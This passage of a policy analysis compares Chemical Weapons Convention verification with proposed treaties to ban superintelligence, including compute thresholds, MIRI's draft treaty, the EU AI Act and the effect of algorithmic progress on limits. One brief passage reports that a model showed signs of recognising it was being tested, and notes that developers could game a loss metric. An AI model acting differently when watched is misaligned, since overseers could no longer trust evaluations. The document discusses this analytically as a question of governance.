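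The lists were incomplete before AI. Kelle counts about 300 billion possible members in just two Novichok families, so chemists already had far more unlisted candidates than anyone could test. AI matters more if it helps people without much training choose among the candidates and carry out the later steps.

The OPCW's working group on AI examined that possibility during 2025. It had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the Scientific Advisory Board, universities and industry. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. The group was also concerned about automated laboratories, where machines run experiments that a user may direct remotely. These laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research but are becoming easier to buy. If they reduce the need for skilled chemists, they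 could change the signs by which governments recognise a weapons programme.

The group made 16 recommendations. Several concern misuse that would not show up in declarations:

- The OPCW should keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that let the public use them without any checks, and should warn the companies about the risks.
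- It should work with member states on a set of warning signs, such as somebody acquiring toxic chemicals with no legitimate reason or making unusual queries on a synthesis platform.
- It should explore AI tools for mapping the chemicals related to known warfare agents, including their likely toxicity and how instruments could detect them.

The last proposal could help inspectors identify chemicals that nobody has made yet, because a model might predict the instrument readings they would produce. But a detailed map of undiscovered poisons would also help weapon-makers, so the OPCW would face the same conflict that kept Novichoks off the schedules, between warning people about a chemical and keeping it secret. It would need to protect the map and share only the parts that inspectors and laboratories required.

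Other recommendations would improve the existing checks. The group wants an AI system to turn declarations into searchable data, with experts reviewing the results. It also suggests using AI to detect inconsistencies, which could help officials with the hundreds of mismatched trade figures they now have to trace. The group recommends hiring data scientists and software engineers too, but this will be difficult while the OPCW cannot pay for its current operations.

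These measures are sensible, but most would help the OPCW analyse information rather than obtain it. A better model cannot find a laboratory that does not appear in the data, and the recommendations give inspectors no new right to enter one. The warning signs are more promising because companies and police could act on them without waiting for the OPCW. The group expected its assessment to become outdated quickly and called for continued monitoring.

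### Do the gaps defeat the system?

A critic could argue that routine inspections cover the wrong sites. Inspectors spend their time at factories that have volunteered information, while a government can keep secret weapons work elsewhere. The poisons used in Salisbury and, if the five governments are right, against Navalny did not require large stocks. Syria hid part of its arsenal from inspectors despite a decade of questions. On this view, the OPCW verifies the behaviour of honest companies and learns about other weapons work when people are poisoned, defectors come forward or governments are overthrown.

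Defenders reply that routine inspections were meant to deter large-scale production, particularly in civilian industry. A poisoner may need only enough to fill a perfume bottle, but an army that plans to use gas across a front needs tonnes of it, along with factories, stores, munitions and trained troops. Work on that scale is hard to hide because it involves purchases, waste and witnesses. Inspections make it risky to produce weapons in a declared plant, and building a secret one costs more and gives intelligence services more to find. Small plots were always mainly a matter for police and intelligence services, which can act whether or not the chemical is on a schedule.

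The reply is persuasive about civilian industry, but less so about Syria, whose hidden weapons were left over from a military programme. There the Convention relied on an honest declaration, backed by the threat of a challenge inspection. Nobody requested one, so it is unknown whether it would have worked. Special teams did expose Syria's declaration as false, but they could not correct it.

Routine inspections therefore make a large programme harder to run, but they cannot confirm that a country has no chemical weapons. The argument about scale would be weaker if AI and automation let a small laboratory do what once took a factory. The 2022 experiment did not show that they can, because it only produced predictions. If small laboratories do gain this ability, being willing to inspect undeclared sites would help more than adding chemicals to the schedules. Members could make their first request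 for a challenge inspection over a modest concern in a cooperative country, so that they have some experience with the procedure before a serious case arises.

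## The case for using the same design against superintelligence

People who want to ban superintelligence face much the same problem as the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They cannot list the dangerous systems in advance, because nobody has built them yet. Developers could get around a ban on today's training methods by using others, and inspectors would have nothing to measure if the ban covered only superintelligence itself. Several proposals therefore combine a broad ban with limits on computing power. Some cite the Convention, mostly for its institutions and inspections, but they do not compare their bans with the general purpose criterion. That comparison comes from an outside analyst.

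### Why measure computing power

Developers train a modern AI model by using chips to perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal settings. A regulator can estimate the total, counted in FLOP, before training begins, from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. Nobody can confidently predict what the finished model will be able to do. A compute threshold, which is a legal limit or trigger set at a number of FLOP, therefore uses a measurable quantity in place of the abilities that worry people.

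*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk. It prefers them to tests of a model's abilities, because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, but it would still use tests to adjust the threshold. For example, if a new model matched an older one's results with a quarter of the computing, the regulator could cut the threshold to a quarter. The paper, whose authors include a member of the campaign group PauseAI, names the Convention as a model for its proposed regime, along with nuclear safeguards and export controls.

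Computing power may even be easier to monitor than chemicals. More training has generally produced more capable models, so a FLOP count gives a rough idea of how dangerous a model might be. A large stock of phosgene is no more poisonous per gram than a small one, so tonnage measures only how much of a chemical a plant has. The supply of AI chips is also very concentrated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out in its *Summary* (2026) that Nvidia designs most of these chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. By contrast, states declare about 5,500 chemical sites to the OPCW.

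A treaty that only limited computing power would leave a dangerous system legal if someone found a way to train it under the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti helped to write, had such a limit as its main provision. A broad ban would also cover dangerous systems trained under the limit, just as the general purpose criterion covered Novichoks before they were on any schedule.

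The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on a broad ban alone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the OPCW and three other arrangements to find lessons for AI. The paper concludes that any AI agreement would probably need effective verification, partly because it took defectors to expose the secret Soviet germ weapons programme. It also recommends giving the leading AI powers extra weight in decisions, offering members access to safe applications, and hiring enough experts to keep up with the technology.

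Five cases are too few to isolate the effect of verification, and countries under inspection have cheated too. An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and Syria hid part of its chemical arsenal from the OPCW for a decade. The study therefore gives good reason to add checks to a ban on superintelligence, but little assurance that they would find a determined government's secret project.

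### A draft treaty

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the most detailed example of the combined approach. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and describe their numbers as guesses.

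Article I forbids states from developing or deploying superintelligence, or seeking to, "by any means". Article II defines it as AI with enough superhuman ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition covers any system with that ability, however it works. The drafters explain that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to reach superintelligence by some other route.

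The Convention also defines a toxic chemical by the harm it can do. But it allows toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, whereas the draft bans superintelligence whatever its purpose. Even a company that wanted to use it only to cure cancer would break the treaty. Inspectors would check the limits in the table rather than apply the draft's definition of superintelligence directly, because nobody can safely test whether a system is able to destroy humanity.

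| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report beforehand, with possible monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden without a special exemption |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden without a special exemption |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Register it and keep it in a monitored facility |

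The upper limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by then 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24. The drafters wanted a safety margin because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The separate limit of 10^23 applies to models that already exist. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might stop anyone from greatly improving them.

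In the reporting band, a government must send the training code and an estimate of the FLOP to a new international agency before a training run begins, and must let the agency's staff examine the data under supervision. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline. The agency can also pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.

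The limit on clusters makes the limit on training easier to enforce. The drafters measure computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster just below the limit could therefore break the ban on training, but only very slowly.

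The drafters concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be hard to find. On their assumptions, 100 hidden H100s would take about four months to reach 10^24 operations and more than three years to reach 10^25, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. The low training limit leaves time to discover a small secret project, as long as training methods do not improve much. To slow such improvements, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. The Convention has no equivalent restriction, since it allows chemists to study toxic chemicals for permitted purposes.

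Each government would have 120 days to register its clusters and move them into declared facilities. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. The agency would continuously monitor how the chips were used, for example with cameras, power measurements, and repeat runs of the work operators had declared. By contrast, OPCW inspectors visit a typical plant making unlisted organic chemicals about once in 32 years. Closer monitoring might be practical for AI because there would be far fewer sites to monitor.

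### What the drafters took from the Convention

The drafters modelled their International Superintelligence Agency on the OPCW and borrowed the names of its organs. All members would vote in a Conference, a Technical Secretariat would do the daily work, and an Executive Council would supervise the Secretariat. The Council would have only 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The drafters compare this arrangement to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

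They also cite the Convention as a precedent for challenge inspections, settling disputes, declaring facilities, controlling sales of important materials and equipment, and withdrawal. One improvement on the Convention is that the Council could propose a challenge inspection based on its own staff's analysis, so no government would have to make the accusation. That might matter a great deal, because no OPCW member appears ever to have requested one.

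But the draft also makes inspections easier to block. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it. The draft instead requires a majority of the Council to approve it, so a powerful state would need far less support to avoid one.

For the training limits, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* relies on other precedents, including a 1974 cap on the size of underground nuclear tests and the 1922 naval treaty, which limited the tonnage of warships. The naval treaty came out of the same Washington conference whose experts thought it impracticable to limit the manufacture of poison gas. Governments could count battleships but could not separate gas for war from gas for industry. Inspectors can count chips, much as governments could count battleships, but chips, like chlorine, have many ordinary uses.

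### Assuming the worst about unauthorised training

One clause in Article II connects the broad ban to the numerical limits. AI development that breaks the training limits without the agency's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

Suppose a national weather service trains a forecasting model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without asking for an exemption. Because the run is unauthorised and over the limit, other states may assume that the service was trying to build superintelligence. Nobody has to prove that this was its intent, and the clause gives the service no explicit right to show that it had another purpose.

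The drafters cite no precedent for this clause, and the Convention's declaration thresholds work differently, because a firm does nothing wrong by crossing one. If a maker of thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient, failed to report its output, it might break national law, but the thiodiglycol would not become a chemical weapon.

Two other parts of the Convention come closer. Article II also puts holders of a toxic chemical under some pressure to explain why they have it, but they can answer by pointing to a permitted purpose and an amount consistent with it. A state that exceeds the one-tonne ceiling for Schedule 1 chemicals breaks the treaty whatever its reasons, but the excess does not prove what it wanted the chemicals for.

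The drafters have a good reason to be stricter. A developer who wants a useful product might create something dangerous by accident, so good intentions would be a poor reason to allow a very large training run. However, Article IV already forbids the run without any assumption about the developer's aims. The assumption matters mainly because Article XII allows states to take "Protective Actions" against efforts to build superintelligence. These include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

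A state could therefore use the assumption to help justify attacking the weather service's computers. The draft limits such attacks. Except in emergencies, states must try other measures first, and the action must be necessary and proportionate. An accused government can also explain itself through the dispute procedure. Still, the clause would be safer if it gave the accused an explicit right to rebut the assumption before anyone used force. This right would not weaken the limit, because the run would remain illegal in the meantime.

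### How the draft has changed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version published for MIRI that November. It keeps the definition, the assumption about unauthorised training and all the limits in the table, but tightens the rules for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. These runs now need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only training techniques on an approved list.

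The approved list reverses the logic of the schedules. A new nerve agent stays off Schedule 1 until states add it, which took decades for the Novichoks. The revised draft forbids a new training technique in large runs until officials approve it. This removes the delay in listing new dangers, though it would also hold up harmless techniques. It would work only if inspectors could recognise an unapproved technique in the code.

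The revised draft no longer has organs like the OPCW's. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. A technical body works under them. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer countries have to consent. They also expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence services to check each other.

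This arrangement may be more realistic, but it gives up some of the Convention's protections. The Council must approve challenge inspections, so under the wording of Article III either power could veto an inspection of itself. The Council's members would also pay the whole regular budget. One large member's arrears have already left the OPCW short of money, and the new body would depend even more on each of its two funders.

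MIRI's May 2026 summary gives the same limits and still credits the Convention for the challenge inspections and the dispute procedure. In a conference version that July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argued that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

### Calling for a ban before defining it

A much shorter proposal has attracted far more public support. On 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, organised their statement. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public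 strongly supports building it.

The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatures soon after the launch. In an American poll the institute released at the same time, 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

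The statement contains no compute threshold and no system of inspection, and its organisers describe superintelligence in two different ways. The statement's introduction refers to AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* by Chase Hardin, requires only "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at 70 per cent of cognitive tasks would therefore be superintelligent under the press release's description but not under the introduction's. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, acknowledged on the podcast Clearer Thinking that there is no one standard definition of superintelligence.

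Max Tegmark, the institute's president, does not think a campaign has to settle this first. According to Mowshowitz, Tegmark argued that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the statement, replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He also doubted that existing AI research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe. He feared that enforcing such a ban worldwide would require an organisation with almost unchecked power.

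The history of chemical weapons supports Tegmark on the order of events, because the Geneva Protocol condemned the use of gas in 1925, long before states agreed on the Convention's definition and checks. But Ball is right that agreeing on a principle does not settle how to enforce it, and negotiators needed another 67 years to finish the Convention's text. Compute limits are an attempt to provide a way to enforce a ban on superintelligence more quickly.

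The signatories also differ on how much they are asking for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but as a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark similarly suggested, in a debate with Ball that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, that companies should meet safety standards set by an "FDA for AI", named after the American agency that approves medicines. Under that approach, the law would need a clear rule about which developers must apply for approval, rather than a perfect definition of superintelligence. A compute threshold could provide that rule.

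### A milder version in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already combines a broad test of capability with a compute threshold. It places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a term unrelated to the general purpose criterion. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

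Companies and officials could argue for a long time about whether a model meets that test, so the Act presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to agree. The Commission can also add a model to the class if it falls below the threshold but its capabilities or impact justify including it.

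Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can change the threshold without putting a new law through the European Parliament.

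The Act's threshold resembles the Convention's declaration thresholds much more than the draft treaty's assumption does. A company that crosses 10^25 FLOP has broken no rule, and it can contest the presumption with facts about its model. The Act also shows that legislators can write a capability test and a compute threshold into the same law. It is much weaker evidence on whether governments would accept an outright ban with foreign inspectors in their data centres. The draft treaty would forbid training starting at a tenth of the compute at which the Act's extra duties begin.

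### The two designs side by side

The table matches the main parts of the Convention with their nearest equivalents in AI proposals.

| Convention | Nearest AI counterpart | Fit | Do the draft's authors cite the Convention for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose criterion | Ban on any AI able to destroy humanity | Partial, because the AI ban ignores purpose | No |
| Schedules of chemicals | Training limits and categories of restricted research | No good counterpart, because nobody can list the dangerous systems | Only for controls on listed precursors |
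| Declaration thresholds | Reports from 10^22 FLOP in the draft, or 10^25 in the EU | Good | No |
| Permitted purposes | Exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | No good counterpart, because no purpose makes superintelligence lawful | No |
| Plants making unlisted organic chemicals | Registered clusters above 16 H100s | Good, because both rules cover versatile equipment | No, they cite declared weapons factories |
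| Challenge inspection | Short-notice inspection of suspected sites | Good, though the Council must approve it | Yes |

The parallel with unlisted plants is probably the most useful one the drafters overlooked. A chemical plant that has made only pesticides can still be inspected because its equipment could make something else. A cluster that runs a chatbot would go on the register for the same reason, even if nobody had ever trained a model on it.

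The draft treaty has no good counterpart to the Convention's permitted purposes, because the two designs are broad in different places. The Convention defines toxic chemicals so broadly that it needs a general exemption, though its routine checks are narrow. The draft treaty bans a kind of system that did not exist when it was drafted, but its checks cover many ordinary models and data centres. A developer with a harmless project above 10^24 FLOP would have to ask for an exemption, which under the original draft needs a two-thirds vote of the Council.

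Supporters can defend this difference by comparing how much harm a mistake could do. A hidden stock of nerve agent might kill thousands of people, but the world could still destroy the rest of it afterwards. The drafters believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so they would rather stop many harmless training runs than miss the one that produces it.

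## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A ban on superintelligence cannot use the exemption for peaceful purposes that makes a broad ban on chemicals workable. Under the general purpose criterion, hospitals, farms and factories can keep poisons for peaceful uses. But people who fear superintelligence expect a disaster even if its developers mean well. The same exemption in an AI treaty would let a company build superintelligence to cure cancer, and in their view that company could kill everyone.

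The danger also arises earlier with AI. If a pesticide laboratory makes a lethal compound by accident, the compound stays in its flask until somebody releases it. MIRI thinks a superintelligent system could act on its own, so its treaty is meant to stop people from building one at all.

### Capability instead of purpose

Supporters of a ban can reply that it should cover systems based on what they are able to do, as MIRI's draft does. But a capability test has no exemption for permitted purposes to limit its scope, so the test alone must distinguish dangerous systems from the rest.

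Supporters can also point out that the Convention's one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals already applies regardless of intention. A government that kept two tonnes of sarin would break the treaty even if it used the sarin only to test gas masks. The Convention's 193 members have accepted this rule, so a limit on AI training that applied equally to cancer researchers and weapons laboratories would have a precedent in arms control.

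The Convention's cap on Schedule 1 chemicals is a weaker precedent than it looks. States set the cap after chemists had established what the chemicals do, and it costs industry little. If the drafters are right that the only safe number of superintelligent systems is zero, any ceiling above zero has to apply to something else, such as the computing used to train ordinary models. The Convention puts no such ceiling on ordinary industry.

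*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Center for a New American Security, draws lessons for military AI from past attempts to restrict weapons. It concludes that early bans on new technologies work better when they focus on the intent behind a weapon than when they focus on technical details, which may change. For example, states successfully banned lasers intended to blind people permanently. The Hague declaration of 1899, however, banned gas-filled projectiles but not gas in canisters, and Germany exploited the gap in the First World War.

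The study uses "intent" to mean the effect a weapon is meant to have, which is closer to a capability than to its owner's motives. The draft treaty's broad ban fits this advice fairly well, since it covers any AI able to destroy humanity, however it works. The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is the kind of technical detail that the study warns about.

### Can anyone judge a system before it exists?

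A chemist can learn how poisonous a new substance is from a very small sample, and the result holds for a tonne of it. The schedules also cover chemicals that nobody has made, because family entries include close relatives of known agents. There is no known superintelligence to compare a new AI system with. A small model trained with the same methods as a planned large one may lack the abilities that would make the large one dangerous.

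Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. Partway through training, developers can take a useful measurement called pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. They would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Such a limit would be closer to a capability test than a FLOP count is, and developers could apply it before reinforcement learning begins.

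Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied the following month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not reflect what the model learns in the second stage. The table shows how much that can matter for four OpenAI models. Its figures come from an account of the exchange by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score combines results from many tests.

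| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its score would be infinitely bad because it would treat any text containing a Z as impossible. They expect auditors to notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Kaplan adds that customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer could worsen the score at almost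 no commercial cost.

Tests of finished models can also mislead because a model, unlike a chemical, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic audited four of its recent models for misaligned behaviour, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best. But it also showed the most signs of recognising that it was in a test, which is one reason Kaplan treats the result as preliminary.

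A treaty does not need a reliable test for superintelligence if it can stop developers well before they reach that level. Article XIII of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would let the agency created by the treaty test models trained within its limits and use the results to revise those limits. This could work if dangerous abilities appear gradually enough to give warning. The jump in ability from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in loss, but tests of the finished models revealed it.

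The capability definition can still state what the ban covers, even if inspectors cannot apply it directly. Inspectors cannot see a chemical owner's intentions either. But investigators can settle many chemical cases after an attack, as they did with chlorine in Syria. If the drafters are right about superintelligence, nobody would be left to investigate, so the AI ban has to rely on its input limits much more than the Convention relies on its schedules.

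### The same amount of computing buys more each year

Limits on chemical inputs work well because chemistry caps how much product they can yield. A factory that gets 2.5 tonnes of plastic from a tonne of phosgene will get about the same next year. Better engineering can reduce waste, but a process that already uses 80 per cent of its raw material can increase its yield by at most a quarter. An inspector can therefore use a yield from ten years ago to check this year's purchases.

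The computing used to train an AI model has no such fixed yield. Researchers keep finding better ways to train models and select data, so they need fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then compared each model's place on the scale with the computing used to train it.

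Their equation is C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training FLOP and log is the natural logarithm. k measures how much extra computing raises capability, and b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes built with the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. That raises capability as much as multiplying the computing by e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six.

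At that rate, a developer who obeyed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP could, after one year, train a model that would have needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began. After two years, the figure would be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 36 times the limit. The drafters set the limit below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, but developers could train a model of that quality within the limit after about seven months.

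The limit on unregistered chips would weaken too. After two years, 16 H100s would do the training work that 576 did at the start. The drafters calculate that a hidden cluster of 100 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but by then it could match the result of that run in about a month. To keep both limits as strict as they were originally, the agency would have to cut the training limit to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP and the chip limit to less than half of one H100. Anyone who owned a single H100 would then have to register it, and the agency would lose the advantage of having only a few large sites to watch.

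Recent disclosures suggest that this is already a practical problem. California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than that. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above the threshold.

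Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this could burden smaller companies and help the best-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, but Anthropic's disclosure four days later contradicted that figure for most of its own models. His broader point will still apply to any threshold that is lowered to keep up with better methods, because each cut brings in developers with less money and smaller legal teams.

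backslashN (2026) drew a gloomier conclusion in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, calling the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had spoken only of most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. The disclosure also weakens the draft treaty less than it weakens American state laws, because the draft's limit is a hundred times lower than 10^26. At sixfold a year, that margin would last about two years and seven months.

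### How much to trust the sixfold figure

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. They got ninefold when they looked for the most efficient models each year instead of the most capable ones. The table shows how these rates would affect the draft's limit. Its last column gives the time until a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that originally took 10^25.

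| Yearly gain | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years | Time to match an original 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | Never |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| Ninefold | 8.1 × 10^25 | 13 months |
| Fiftyfold | 2.5 × 10^27 | 7 months |

The range is wide mainly because few developers publish enough information to estimate k. The researchers had suitable data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The researchers were more suspicious of the third result but had no strong reason to drop it.

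The estimate also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally, so it may be too pessimistic about a low limit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency by 10 per cent at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. If many techniques work like this, a limit of 10^24 will stay effective for longer than the record of the largest models suggests.

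The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a rate ten times higher for developers who are catching up with an existing level of ability. A critic replied that the estimate relied on models whose makers had used large amounts of computing to compensate for inefficient methods, so later models looked much more efficient. The critic would estimate catch-up progress separately from progress at the frontier. A treaty agency would need both figures, because a secret project would probably start by copying what others had already done.

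The pace may also have changed since Ho and colleagues collected their data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Some of that speed-up could come from larger training runs as well as better methods, and the rise in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

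A fixed compute limit would become outdated despite this uncertainty. Even if training efficiency only tripled each year, 10^24 FLOP would achieve after two years what takes nine times as much compute today. Nobody can write a reliable formula for lowering the limit, so somebody would have to keep adjusting it as evidence came in.

### Changing the limits in time

The Convention's procedure for changing the schedules would be far too slow for updating a compute limit. An uncontested change takes about 360 days, and by then a limit would have lost almost five-sixths of its original strength at the sixfold annual rate. The Novichok proposal took 600 days to come into force, long enough for a limit to become 19 times weaker at the same rate.

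The draft treaty would let its Director-General immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that states must register, or the boundaries of restricted research when inaction "poses a security risk". The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would first try for consensus, but after 24 hours a majority of the members present and voting could decide. A quorum is ten of the 15 members, so six votes could be enough to change a limit for every country.

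Under the Convention, any member can object to a change in the schedules and take it to the full Conference. The draft in If Anyone Builds It gives an ordinary member no comparable right to challenge a change to a threshold. It protects its main text much better, because a single negative vote can block an amendment under *Article XIV*. But the thresholds determine what a country's companies and universities may do. A state might join because its researchers could work freely below 10^22 FLOP, then find that a Council on which it had no seat had lowered that limit.

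A state that wanted to leave the AI treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. Even after it left, other states could take military action against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. States would therefore be consenting to limits that others could tighten later, with no practical way to leave.

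A sudden cut in the limit could also catch people who had obeyed the rules. Suppose a university reports a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, hears nothing for 30 days and lawfully begins. If the Director-General then lowers the limit to 5 × 10^23, the run exceeds it, and the agency never explicitly authorised the run. On a literal reading of Article II, other states must assume that the university is trying to build superintelligence. The drafters could fix this with a clause that protects runs already under way or gives their operators time to stop. The Convention gives states 180 days to prepare for a new schedule entry, which would be too long here, but two weeks might be enough.

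Requiring every member to agree would create the opposite problem. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology whose members decide by consensus. Critics have accused Russia of single-handedly blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists. If a compute treaty had the same rule, any member that benefited from outdated limits could block updates to them.

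States could keep more say over the limit by agreeing on a timetable of cuts when they join. If methods improve sixfold a year, the limit would have to halve about every four and a half months to stay equally strict. The Council could vote to skip a cut if tests showed that methods had improved less than expected. States would know from the start roughly how far the limit might fall, and emergency powers would be needed only if progress sped up. This seems a better balance than the draft's, though it would still rest on a very uncertain estimate.

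### Limits on research

The drafters also try to keep the limits from becoming outdated by stopping the methods from improving. Article VIII restricts research that would make frontier models more capable or AI more efficient to develop or use. The restrictions extend to research on training with widely available hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. The agency would sort this research into "Controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and "Banned" work, which nobody may fund, teach or publish.

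If the restrictions succeeded, the sixfold gains would stop and a fixed limit would keep its meaning. The restrictions would also prevent what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang, in which developers who may not train stronger models keep improving their methods and build up progress they cannot use. Anyone who stole those methods or broke the agreement could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss even without controls on research, because they think the delay would be worthwhile, but they would much prefer to limit both.

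It is harder to see how anyone would enforce such controls. The Washington subcommittee of 1922 thought them impossible for research on war gases. A chemist needs materials to turn an idea into a weapon, but a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics and code, which its inventor can send abroad in seconds.

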